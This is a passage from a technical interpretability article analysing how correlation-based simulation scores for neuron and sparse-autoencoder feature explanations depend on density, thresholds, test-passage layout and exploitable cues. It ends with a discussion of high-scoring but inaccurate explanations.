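The flags now match the active tokens exactly, so q = p, m₁ = μ and m₀ = 0. The mean square of the activations over all tokens is pμ²(1 + κ²). Subtracting the square of the overall mean, (pμ)², leaves a variance of

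σ² = pμ²(1 − p + κ²)

and the general formula becomes

r = √[(1 − p) / (1 − p + κ²)]

This is the attainable score for a predictor that uses only whether the unit is on or off. It can output only one value for each state, and changing those values can't raise the correlation.

An on/off predictor scores below 1 because it can account for only one of the two parts of the variance. It can account for the difference between on and off, which contributes p(1 − p)μ², but not for the differences in strength among the active tokens, which contribute pκ²μ². As p falls, the ratio of the first part to the second, (1 − p)/κ², rises, so a sparser unit has a higher attainable score if κ stays the same.

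| Density | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 0.1% | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

Most of the gain comes before density falls to 10%. Below that, 1 − p is close to 1, so the score is close to its limit of 1/√(1 + κ²). Most SAE features have densities well below 10%, so κ affects their scores much more than density does. Increasing κ from 0.5 to 2 halves the attainable score, whereas reducing density from 10% to 0.1% raises it by at most 0.02.

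The formula also shows when Paulo and colleagues are right that an on/off predictor could capture most of a sparse feature's variance. The share it captures is r², or (1 − p)/(1 − p + κ²). This is more than half only if κ² is less than 1 − p, so κ must be below 1 for a very sparse feature. If the nonzero activations follow an exponential distribution, κ is 1 and the on/off predictor captures just under half of the variance. If they have a longer tail, it captures less, however sparse the feature is. Paulo and colleagues compare SAE activations to zero-inflated data, which mix many zeros with some other distribution. Their claim depends on that other distribution having a fairly small spread.

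Quirke and colleagues built SAEs in which κ is 0 by design. Their binary SAEs set every positive activation to 1, because they were concerned that an ordinary SAE might hide uninterpretable information in the exact strength of its features. If someone took an existing feature with κ = 1 and low density and made it binary, the attainable on/off score would rise from 0.71 to 1, even though the feature would be active on the same tokens and could keep the same explanation. (Quirke and colleagues trained new features and scored them by fuzzing and detection, so they did not measure this effect.)

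### How the two effects combine

With fixed error rates, rarer units score lower. With perfect knowledge of when the unit is on and fixed κ, they score higher. These results don't conflict, because each holds something different constant, and a single formula contains both. Let the unit vary in strength, let the simulator have hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, and assume that it is as likely to catch a weak activation as a strong one. The mean activation on flagged tokens is then μph/q, and the same steps as before give

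r = (h − f) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))] × √[(1 − p) / (1 − p + κ²)]

The score is the product of the two earlier results. One factor measures how well the simulator predicts when the unit is on, and the other is the highest score possible from predicting that perfectly. How the score changes as p falls depends mainly on how the false-alarm rate f changes. The table below uses h = 0.8 and κ = 1, first with f fixed at 1% and then with f set to a tenth of the density.

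| Density | Score with f = 1% | Score with f = density/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.83 × 0.69 = 0.57 | 0.83 × 0.69 = 0.57 |
| 1% | 0.59 × 0.71 = 0.42 | 0.84 × 0.71 = 0.59 |
| 0.1% | 0.24 × 0.71 = 0.17 | 0.84 × 0.71 = 0.60 |

If the false-alarm rate stays fixed as units get sparser, the first factor falls sharply, and the small gain in the second can't make up for it. If the false-alarm rate falls in proportion to the unit's firing rate, precision stays nearly constant and sparser units score slightly higher.

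A simulation in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) confirms the second pattern for on/off units. It started with predictions that matched the unit exactly, then either removed half of the flags at random, which halves recall, or added wrong flags until the total doubled, which halves precision. The results correspond to the following correlations.

| Density | Half the flags removed | Number of flags doubled |
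|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Both columns settle at √0.5, which is what the approximation √(precision × recall) gives. When precision and recall are constant, density has almost no effect on the correlation below about 1%. (At a density of 49.9%, doubling the flags means flagging nearly every token, so the score is close to zero.)

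Which pattern is more realistic depends on where the false alarms come from. Some come from the explanation. For the neuron that responds only to financial banks, the explanation "the word 'bank'" causes a false alarm at every mention of a river bank. A similar explanation naming a rarer word would cause fewer false alarms, roughly in proportion to the word's frequency. Other false alarms come from the simulator, which may misread the explanation or wrongly predict activity on ordinary words. There is no obvious reason for these errors to become rarer when the unit fires less often.

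A short test on a single unit cannot measure a very low false-alarm rate. A simulator with a rate of one in 10,000 would make 0.06 false alarms on average in 640 tokens, so a test of that size could not distinguish it from a simulator that makes none. In these formulas, p is the share of active tokens in the test. It can be far higher than the unit's density in ordinary text if the experimenter adds passages where the unit activates most strongly.

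### Rescaling and thresholds

Multiplying all of a unit's activations by a positive number α and adding a constant β does not change their correlation with the simulated activations. Adding β shifts the mean by the same amount as every activation, so deviations from the mean stay the same. Multiplying by α scales both the covariance in the numerator and the unit's standard deviation in the denominator by α, so α cancels. Scaling and shifting the simulated activations in this way doesn't change the correlation either. A dictionary whose activations are all ten times larger than another's therefore gets no advantage from the larger scale.

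OpenAI's scoring code relies on this property. The file *neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py* describes the score as the correlation between normalised simulated activations and unnormalised true ones. The same file defines an alternative score that depends on scale: 1 minus the ratio of the mean absolute error to the mean absolute activation. In the eight-token "days of the week" example, where the correlation was 0.70, the alternative score is 0.25. Doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged but lower the alternative score to −0.5.

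Stretching some parts of the range more than others can change the score, even if it keeps the activations in the same order. Chen gives the example of a unit with activations 0, 1 and 2 and a simulator that predicts them exactly, for a score of 1. Squaring the predictions gives 0, 1 and 4, which lowers the score to 0.96.

A threshold changes the scale much more drastically, because it gives every activation below it the same value. Suppose a unit's activations follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as the sum of many small independent influences roughly would. Suppose also that the simulator flags exactly the top 1% of tokens. Those are the tokens with activations above 2.326, and their mean activation is 2.665. The other 99% must average −0.027 for the overall mean to be 0. The general formula then gives

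r = (2.665 + 0.027) × √(0.01 × 0.99) / 1 ≈ 0.27

The simulator identifies the top 1% of tokens without error but scores 0.27, so its flags account for about 7% of the variance. Nearly all of the variance is among the other tokens, for which it always predicts the same value.

If we replace the unit's activation with its excess over the threshold, 2.5 becomes 0.174 and everything below 2.326 becomes 0. The simulator flags the same tokens as before, and these are now exactly the tokens where the unit is on. The nonzero activations have a mean of 0.339 and a standard deviation of 0.311, so κ is 0.92 and the on/off formula gives a score of 0.73. The score is 0.46 higher than before because thresholding removed variation that the simulator had failed to predict.

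A threshold can also set the lower activations to zero and leave the higher ones unchanged. The table compares the two versions for simulators that flag exactly the tokens whose activations are above the threshold.

| Tokens above the threshold | Original unit | Only the excess kept | Full value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
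| 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Keeping the full value produces almost perfect scores at low density. In the 1% row, the surviving activations all lie above 2.326 and few are much higher, so their standard deviation is only 12% of their mean, while the excesses start at zero and vary widely relative to their mean. The first row is an exception because a threshold of 0 removes the negative half of the distribution, which the flags had helped to predict.

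The choice of activation function in an SAE may matter for the same reason. An SAE that uses ReLU with a negative bias outputs the excess over a threshold, while one that uses TopK keeps the full value of the activations it selects. Features from two such SAEs could be active on the same tokens and still have quite different on/off scores. Real dictionaries won't match the table closely, because training changes the features and the TopK cut-off varies from token to token.

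Even a threshold at zero, which Cunningham and colleagues applied to their baseline of random directions, raises the score. If a direction's activations are normally distributed, the score of a simulator that flags the top 1% rises from 0.27 to 0.39. This made the baseline harder for SAE features to beat.

### When one activation dominates

The correlation depends on squared deviations, so a single large activation can outweigh many small ones. For example, in a test of 640 tokens, a unit might have an activation of 10 on one token, 1 on nine others and 0 on the remaining 630. The largest activation then contributes 100 of the 109 in the sum of squared activations. Three simulators that make only yes-or-no predictions get very different scores on this test.

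| Tokens flagged | Correct flags | Active tokens missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the largest | 1 | 9 | 0.96 |
| The other nine | 9 | 1 | 0.28 |
| All ten | 10 | 0 | 0.57 |

These numbers come from the general formula. The activations have a standard deviation of about 0.412. If the simulator flags only the largest token, the gap between the averages is 10 − 9/639, or 9.99, and √(q(1 − q)) is 0.0395, so r is 0.96. If it flags only the other nine, the gap is 1 − 10/631, or 0.98, and √(q(1 − q)) is 0.118, so r is 0.28.

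The last row is the most troubling. Its simulator flags every active token and no inactive ones, yet it scores 0.57, well below the 0.96 of the simulator that missed nine active tokens out of ten. The 0.57 is again the on/off attainable score, here with κ = 1.42. Once the simulator has flagged the token with the largest activation, flagging the others lowers the score unless it also predicts that they are weaker. An explanation that mentions everything the unit responds to can therefore score worse than one that covers only the strongest case.

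The same thing happens with less extreme distributions. If a rare unit's nonzero activations follow an exponential distribution, flagging all of them scores 0.71, flagging only the strongest 70% scores 0.80, and flagging only the strongest 37% scores 0.86, the highest score any cut-off can reach. This might matter for a feature that Quirke and colleagues describe. In the top seven tenths of its activation range, the feature appears to respond to documentation strings in Python code, while its weaker activations occur in many unrelated contexts. If its activations were roughly exponential and simulators made only yes-or-no predictions, a simulator that flagged only the documentation strings would score higher than one that also flagged every weak activation, so the correlation would give people no incentive to look for what the weak activations have in common.

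Comparisons between simulators can also depend on how much weight the large activations get. Chen ran Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers, on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons and compared its predictions with the GPT-4 predictions that OpenAI had published. Jev had the higher mean Pearson correlation, 0.197 against 0.160. That lead disappeared with the Spearman correlation, which replaces each value with its rank and so uses only the order of the values. Jev scored 0.074 and GPT-4 scored 0.083, a difference that could be due to chance.

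Using ranks is not a good solution for sparse units, however. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed half of the correct flags on simulated units with a density of 1%, the Pearson correlation fell by 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the Spearman correlation fell by only 0.008. They explain that the Spearman score depends largely on the majority of inputs, where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. A large error on the few inputs that matter most therefore barely changes the score.

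If one token determines the score, the score is also unreliable, because another sample of text might not contain a token like it. The usual confidence intervals for a correlation can be much too narrow for data this skewed. *statistical takes for mech interp research and beyond*, a post on LessWrong, recommends a percentile bootstrap instead. This method redraws the data at random with replacement many times, recalculates the correlation each time and reports the range that contains, say, the middle 95% of the results. In the example with 640 tokens, about 37% of redraws would leave out the largest activation. The simulator that flags all ten active tokens scores 0.57 on the original sample, but it scores 1 on those redraws and usually about 0.6 on the others.

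A strong activation's weight in the correlation may also be out of proportion to its effect in the network. In the example, the token with the largest activation is 0.16% of the test and supplies 92% of the sum of squares. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* measured causal effects in ResNet-50, an image classifier, by setting each neuron to zero and recording how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. SAE features may differ, since they are inactive on most inputs and setting them to zero there changes nothing. But for neurons like those in ResNet-50, a simulator could get a high correlation by predicting a few strong activations and miss the inputs on which the neuron has most of its effect.

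## How the choice and layout of test text change the score

The formulas for the correlation use the share of active tokens in the test, which depends on the passages the experimenter picks. A test can contain fifty times as many active tokens as ordinary text, and this alone can triple a score. The layout of the passages can also let a rule that doesn't use the explanation outscore a language model that does, if the active token is usually in the middle or if wrong items contain more marks than right ones.

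### How top passages change a unit's density

Take the simulator from the previous section, which flags 80% of active tokens and 1% of inactive ones. On a unit that is active on 0.1% of ordinary tokens, it scores 0.24. Now use top-and-random sampling, so that half of the test consists of the unit's strongest passages. If 10% of the tokens in those passages are active (six or seven in each 64-token passage), then about 5% of all the tokens in the test are active, and the score becomes

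r = (0.8 − 0.01) × √[0.05 × 0.95 / (0.0495 × 0.9505)] ≈ 0.79

In a test of 640 tokens, the simulator would now make about 26 correct flags and 6 false alarms. In 640 tokens of ordinary text, it would average about 0.5 correct flags and 6 false alarms. The explanation and the simulator's error rates are the same in both cases.

A dense unit gains much less. The table uses the same simulator on five on/off units, with invented densities for the top passages.

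| Density in ordinary text | Density in top passages | Density in the mixed test | Score on ordinary text | Score on the mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 5.0% | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 5.1% | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 0.80 | 0.73 |

At 10% density, correct flags already outnumber false alarms by nine to one in ordinary text, so adding active tokens can raise the score only a little. There is also less room to add them, because a unit that is active on one token in ten can't become fifty times as common. Above a density of about 20%, extra active tokens start to lower the score, because the simulator fails to flag a fifth of them. In the last row, about a third of the tokens it leaves unflagged are active.

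On ordinary text, the 10% unit outscores the 0.01% unit by 0.75. On the mixture, the gap is less than 0.1, so the penalty for being rare nearly disappears. But the score now depends on how many active tokens the top passages contain. If the 0.1% unit is active only once in each of its five top passages, the density of the test is about 0.8%, and the score is 0.56 instead of 0.79. Two equally rare units with equally good explanations can therefore differ by 0.23 because one of them is active in bursts.

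Using shorter passages has the same effect as using more top passages. Neuronpedia stores examples for some features as windows of 17 tokens, and Chen describes stored tests with twenty windows that activate the feature and five that don't. If a feature is active on one token in each of the twenty, 4.7% of the tokens are active and our simulator scores 0.79. Trimming the text around each active token can therefore raise the score as much as bursty firing does.

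### Filters that depend on density

Researchers often drop some passages or units before scoring, and these filters affect rare units most. For example, Cunningham and colleagues require a random passage to show some variation in the unit's activation, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the same rule. For an on/off unit, a passage passes only if it has at least one active token and at least one inactive one. Any 64-token passage that passes therefore has a density of at least 1/64, or 1.6%, however rare the unit is.

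If a unit is active on a fraction p of tokens, and those tokens are scattered independently, a random 64-token passage contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴. Among the passages that do, the density of active tokens is p divided by this probability.

| Density in ordinary text | Passages that pass | Density among them | Score without the filter | Score with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
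| 0.01% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 1.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 47% | 2.1% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 10% | 0.83 | 0.83 |

A "random-only" score with this filter therefore differs greatly from a score on ordinary text, at least for rare units. The filter also makes the random passages more like the top ones, because both now contain something the unit responds to. A simulator that can only tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones will gain less from that ability.

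The companion rule, a minimum of 20 varying passages in 50,000, excludes some units altogether, and which ones it excludes depends on burstiness as well as density. The 50,000 passages contain 3.2 million tokens, so a unit that is active once per passage needs a density of only 0.0006% to qualify. A unit with a density of 0.005% is active on 160 tokens. It qualifies easily if those tokens are scattered over 160 passages, but it gets no score if they come in bursts of ten, because they then fall in only 16 passages.

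How many units a filter removes depends on the dictionary and the text. Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of RedPajama, a web-text dataset, and about 30% of the features activated 200 times or fewer. For an SAE with about 16,000 features on the same model, the share was around 10%. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, the larger SAE's share fell to 15%. Longer contexts also left fewer features inactive. On RedPajama, 15% of the larger SAE's features never activated with contexts of 256 tokens, compared with 5% with contexts of 1,024.

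Suppose features need at least 200 activations to be scored, and suppose (these scores are invented) that common features average 0.60 and rare ones 0.30. Rare features make up 30% of the larger dictionary and 10% of the smaller one, so over all features the larger would average 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.51, and the smaller 0.57. After the filter removed the rare features, both would average 0.60, hiding a real difference between the dictionaries.

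Van der Ben and colleagues used samples of 10,000 passages of 32 tokens. They drew 2,000 candidate features of an SAE for the model Apertus-8B to find about 250 that were active enough to study, so their results for that model describe roughly the most active eighth of the dictionary. Requiring ten activating passages per feature instead of one cut the 264 features they had found to 130. The corpus also mattered. Of the features they sampled from an SAE for Pythia-160M, 258 were active in the Pile sample but only 215 in the Wikipedia sample. The mean simulation score for that model ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four corpora. Some of that range may be legitimate, since a feature for program code would rarely activate on encyclopedia text.

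### Tests with a fixed share of active passages

Detection and fuzzing avoid part of the problem because the experimenter decides how many active and inactive items to include. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 passages on which a feature is active and 50 random ones on which it isn't. If a model correctly labels 80% of active passages and mislabels 5% of inactive ones, its balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.95)/2 = 0.875, whatever the feature's density. This makes scores comparable across features, but the score doesn't measure how well the explanation would do on ordinary text. If one passage in ten of ordinary text activates the feature, 64% of the passages this model labels active will be active, compared with under 2% if one in a thousand does.

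The choice of active passages still affects the score. Paulo and colleagues tested more than 500 features, each on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, with ten active passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range. Explanations written only from the strongest examples worked well for ruling out inactive passages but less well on weakly active ones. A test using only the strongest passages would have missed this weakness. *DECODE* (2026) also samples across the range, taking five examples from each quarter, whereas van der Ben and colleagues use the ten strongest passages for detection. The same explanation could easily get different scores on these two tests.

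The inactive passages can also be easy or hard. Random text is easy because it usually has nothing to do with the feature, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds a harder set of inactive passages, on which a different feature that writes a similar direction into the network is active.

### Recognising the passage or recognising the token

A simulator's predictions can correlate with a unit's activations because the simulator identifies the relevant passages or because it identifies the active tokens within a passage. The simulation score pools all the tokens in a test, so it mixes these two abilities.

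Suppose a test has two passages of four tokens each. The true activations are 0, 8, 0 and 4 in the top passage and all 0 in the random passage. A simulator that predicts 1 on every token of the top passage and 0 on every token of the random one scores 0.54, even though it does not distinguish the active tokens in the top passage from the inactive ones.

To see where this number comes from, write each activation as the mean of its passage plus a deviation from that mean. The deviations within a passage add up to zero, so they are uncorrelated with anything that is constant across the passage. The variance therefore splits exactly into a part between passages and a part within them, and so does the covariance between true and simulated activations. Let η² be the share of the true variance that lies between passages, and η̂² the same share for the simulated activations. Chen gives the resulting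 identity:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between the true and simulated deviations within passages, and r_b is the correlation between the true and simulated passage means, weighted by passage length. If the simulated activations are constant within each passage, η̂ is 1, the first term is zero and the score is r_b η. Such a simulator can score at most η, which it reaches by predicting every passage's mean correctly. In the tiny test, the total sum of squares is 62, of which 18 is between passages, so η is √(18/62), or 0.54.

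Top-and-random sampling makes η large because it mixes passages with very different mean activations. Suppose an on/off unit is active on a share d of the tokens in its top passages and on none in the random ones. With equal numbers of top and random passages, η = √[d/(2 − d)].

| Share of tokens active in top passages | Score from recognising passages alone |
|---|---|
| 1.6% (one in 64) | 0.09 |
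| 10% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

An explanation can therefore score very well on a unit that stays active through whole passages, such as any text full of numbers, even if the explanation predicts nothing about individual tokens. That score is fair if the unit tracks the subject of a passage. But if the unit's activation also varies from word to word, the explanation misses that variation and the score barely reflects this.

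Chen measured how much this matters for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from the data that Bills and colleagues released. Each score in this table is an average over the same neurons and passages.

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's simulator, using the explanation | 0.160 |
| Predicting activity on every token of the first five passages | 0.227 |
| Knowing each passage's true mean activation (η) | 0.288 |

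The first-five rule works because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top passages before the random ones. It outscored GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen thought of the rule only after seeing the data, but this matters little because the rule has nothing to tune. More importantly, GPT-4's simulator did not see the order of the passages. The comparison shows how much of the score was available to anyone who knew which passages were the top five, and it is not evidence that GPT-4 cheated.

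Most of GPT-4's modest score probably comes from picking out tokens within passages, even though a rule that cannot do this scored higher. GPT-4's average correlation was 0.143 within passages and 0.270 between passage means. Putting these averages into the identity gives contributions of roughly 0.13 from within passages and 0.02 from between them. This is only an estimate, because the quantities vary together across neurons.

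The split also changes how to interpret a comparison between simulators. Jev led GPT-4 by 0.037 on these neurons, and 0.027 of that lead came from between passages. Jev's predictions differed more from one passage to another than GPT-4's did. With shuffled explanations Jev scored only 0.017, so it was using the explanations to recognise the passages, which is a real ability. But someone who wants a simulator to find the right tokens would gain much less from Jev than the overall scores suggest.

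A simulator can raise its score by hedging. In the tiny test, if the simulator predicts 5 on the first token of the top passage, which is wrong, and 0 everywhere else, it scores −0.20. If it then adds 5 to its prediction for each of the four tokens in that passage, its highest prediction is still on the wrong token, but its score rises to 0.29.

The wording of a prompt can determine which ability a test measures. Van der Ben and colleagues define the simulation score as a correlation over tokens, but in the simulation prompt they print, they ask for only one number per text. If they used the prompt as printed, their simulation scores contain no information about tokens within a passage.

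### Where the active token sits

Neuronpedia cuts its 17-token windows around the token with the strongest activation, so the peak usually falls on the ninth token. Chen checked 500 random features of an SAE for GPT-2 small and found the peak exactly in the centre in 91.3% of the activating windows. The centre rule, which flags only the middle token, had an average simulation score of 0.732 on them.

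Simulators that read the explanation scored lower than the centre rule. On 49 other features of the same SAE that Chen studied more closely, the centre rule scored 0.72, Jev 0.478 and the open model Llama-3.1-8B 0.386. As with the first-five rule, a simulator given no information about the layout has no obvious way to exploit it, but a simulator trained on such windows does. Chen trained a small language model on the windows of 360 features to predict which tokens were active, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same architecture trained without explanations scored 0.438, so over four fifths of the score was available without any description of the feature.

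The first model had nevertheless come to depend on its explanations, since shuffling them cut its score to 31% of the original value. The original score alone could not show this dependence, because a model that had never been given an explanation scored nearly as well.

In some other tests, the cue is absent or doesn't help. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use windows of 127 tokens in which the peak activation can fall anywhere, and the centre rule scores 0.003 there. SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs, centres its windows but uses them for detection, with no tokens marked. Knowing that the middle token would be the active one doesn't help a model decide whether the passage activates the feature.

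### Which tokens carry marks

In fuzzing, the positions of the marks can reveal whether an item is marked correctly. In a correctly marked item, Neuronpedia's program marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in the window, which nearly always includes the centre. In an incorrectly marked item, it marks a fixed number of tokens at random positions. It resets the random number generator to the same starting value each time, so the marks fall on the same positions in every incorrect item for a given feature, and almost never on the centre.

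A rule that answers "right" whenever the centre token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 1,001 stored runs, while the language models that had read the explanations averaged 0.838 on the same items.

Chen reconstructed the marks because Neuronpedia stores each item's text, activations and verdict but not which tokens the program marked. The reconstruction relies on the program's current code and on an inference about which version produced the runs. The marks on right items, and the number of marks on wrong ones, follow from the stored activations. Only the positions on wrong items depend on the inferred starting value. If those positions were uniformly random, the centre rule would reach 0.880 and beat the language models on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is no better than chance.

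A different rule, which only counts marks and doesn't depend on the positions, reached 0.969. It works because wrong items carry more marks than right ones, 3.6 on average against 1.9. The program sets the number of marks on a wrong item from the average number of active tokens in the right items, but it leaves the weaker active tokens in the right items unmarked. This is the more convincing of the two results, since it would hold even if there were a mistake about the starting value.

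The cue differs between programs. EleutherAI's Delphi marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every wrong item but in only 4.3% of right items.

| Items | Position rule | Counting rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi, default settings | 0.978 | 0.944 | none stored |

The position rule uses the centre token for Neuronpedia and the 25th token for Delphi. The Gemma row covers only 27 runs on 12 features. Chen also found a more ordinary leak in Delphi, which draws the explainer's examples and the test examples from the same starting value. As a result, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature.

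The language models rarely followed the centre cue when it disagreed with the right answer, which happened on only 16 items per model. They accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 right items with no mark in the centre and rejected all 5 wrong items that had one. However, 16 items are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The number of marks could affect a model's score even if the model notices no pattern in them. Features that were easy for the counting rule also tended to be easier for the language models, with rank correlations of about 0.3. Under the fuzzing prompt that van der Ben and colleagues print, a model should accept an item only if every marked token fits the explanation. If a model mistakenly accepted each irrelevant token 30% of the time, independently of the others, it would accept a wrong item with two marks 9% of the time, but one with four marks less than 1% of the time. Since the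 program gives more marks to features that are active on more tokens per window, their wrong items would be easier to reject. The fuzzing score would then depend on density within passages, even though the balanced design was supposed to remove the effect of density.

*DECODE* takes its examples from Neuronpedia and makes wrong items by marking random tokens that don't activate the feature. If its windows are centred on the peak activation, the centre token of a wrong item is almost never marked, so the centre rule should work on *DECODE* too.

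### Does the position cue reorder features?

The position cue would do little harm to a ranking of features if it raised every feature's score by the same amount. Chen tested whether the cue changes the ranking, and wrote down the criterion before running the analysis. Jev scored 49 features twice, once on Neuronpedia's centred windows and once on windows of ordinary web text in which the peak could fall anywhere. Chen would conclude that the cue did harm if Jev's scores on the centred windows followed the centre rule's scores more closely than they followed Jev's scores on ordinary text.

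The rank correlation was 0.512 with the centre rule and 0.732 with the scores on ordinary text, a difference of −0.221 (95% interval −0.52 to 0.06). Chen concluded that the layout affects the scores but that the test had not shown any harm to the ranking.

The test could easily have missed a moderate effect. It covered one simulator, one SAE and 49 features. Chen also tried the criterion on artificial rankings that mixed the centre rule's scores with the scores on ordinary text. The criterion first detected harm when the centre rule had a weight of 0.6, and detected it reliably only from 0.7. The layout could therefore have had half the weight in a ranking without triggering the criterion.

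However, contamination explains only part of the 0.512 correlation with the centre rule. The centre rule does best on features that are active on one token, at a similar strength each time, and these may well be the easiest features to explain. When Chen controlled for the centre rule's scores, Jev's two sets of scores still had a correlation of 0.710.

A second test was whether the cue changes which explanation scores highest. The 49 features had 105 explanations in total. For 36 of the features, the same explanation scored highest on both the centred windows and ordinary text. But the top explanation differed between two halves of the same set of windows about as often as it differed between the two sets. With only ten windows of ordinary text per feature, the scores were too noisy to show whether the cue made a difference.

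Jev's mean score fell from 0.478 on the centred windows to 0.331 on ordinary text, and it fell for 44 of the 49 features. The two sets differ in the density of active tokens as well as the position of the peak. The ordinary windows are 64 tokens long and half of them are random, so active tokens are much rarer in them. If a feature is active once per relevant window, the score of our simulator with fixed error rates would drop from 0.79 to about 0.56. That is a 29% drop, compared with 31% for Jev's mean. The close match is partly luck, since real features don't all behave this way, but it suggests that density could account for most of the fall without the position cue. Such a fall would leave the order of features within one dictionary mostly intact, but it could decide a comparison between two dictionaries scored on windows of different lengths, a case that Chen did not test.

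## Wrong explanations that score well

A rule that never reads the explanation can score well because of how the test is built. An explanation can also score well while describing the unit wrongly. Some wrong explanations are adversarial, meaning that a person or program built or selected them to score well without describing the unit correctly. Most are honest mistakes, in which the explainer describes the examples it saw too broadly or too narrowly. In examples from Oikarinen and colleagues, "animals" is too broad for a unit that is active only on dogs, and "black cat" is too narrow for a unit that is active on all cats. Descriptions of polysemantic units tend to be too narrow because they mention only one of several meanings. Descriptions of units that depend on context tend to be too broad because they leave the context out.

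The same wrong explanation can come from an honest mistake or from a search that picks the highest-scoring of a hundred candidates. If a test doesn't penalise the error, the explanation will get the same high score either way, and a search will tend to find it.

### Errors that the test rarely samples

For the EleutherAI feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the broad explanation "the word 'stop'" scores about 0.32 on ordinary text. Suppose a top-and-random test has five top excerpts, each with one active "stop", and five random excerpts of 64 tokens. If "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, only about 3% of such tests will have a "stop" in the random excerpts. In nearly all the others, the explanation makes no mistakes and can score 1. But a narrow explanation that fits only one of the five active tokens scores about 0.45, even with no false alarms.

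Huang and colleagues made the same point with a neuron that is active only on "2000" and the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". If a fraction n of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts exposes the mistake is 1 − (1 − n)⁵, or roughly 5n when n is small. For n = 0.001, the chance is about 0.5%. The real chance is probably higher, because text that mentions 2000 often mentions 2001, so the top excerpts might also expose the mistake.

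OpenAI's team knew about the problem. In their paper, Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with being the first to notice that explanations were overly broad.

### The 2023 audit of GPT-4's best explanations

Huang and colleagues measured how accurate OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations were. The 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote these explanations for neurons in GPT-2 XL, and later explainers may do better. But the audit is still a good example of how a poor explanation can score well.

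Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a set of words and phrases, and as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on exactly those strings. To test whether the neuron was active on the strings in the set, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each one. To test whether it was also active on other strings, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated it and asked GPT-3.5 whether each fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the incorrect and ambiguous ones.

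On average, the neurons were active on about 64% of the strings that fit their explanations (precision of 0.64), and about half of the strings that activated the neurons fit the explanations (recall of 0.50). The mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. It was 0 when Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons, so GPT-4's explanations contained information about their neurons.

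OpenAI claimed only that an explanation scoring above 0.8 accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. The audit was stricter. It counts any activation above zero as active, so a faint response to an unrelated word lowers recall as much as a strong one. It also counts each string once, however rare the string is in ordinary text. The audit can therefore detect the "2001" mistake, but its precision and recall don't show how often the explanation would be wrong on ordinary text.

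Among the 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. Among explanations with high simulation scores, then, the exact score was no guide to which were more accurate. This does not show that simulation scores carry no information, because all 300 were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation over such a narrow range is usually weak.

One neuron's explanation was "days of the week", but the neuron was often inactive on days that did not follow the word "on", and it was active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". The explanation was therefore both too broad and too narrow. A top-and-random test could easily miss both errors if the top excerpts all contained phrases like "on Monday".

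Another neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in only one adjective, such as "negligible" or "drastic" before "impact on the economy". The neuron responded about equally to both kinds of adjective. In a sample of 100 explanations that left out some of a neuron's activity, at least six left out activity on the opposite of the stated concept. More often, the neuron was active on something coherent but unrelated to its explanation.

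Some explanations are too vague to be clearly right or wrong. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". This description might or might not include pasta, so the score depends on how the simulator interprets it. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, leave less room for interpretation, and Huang and colleagues found that they had higher precision (0.78 against 0.62).

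### The causal test

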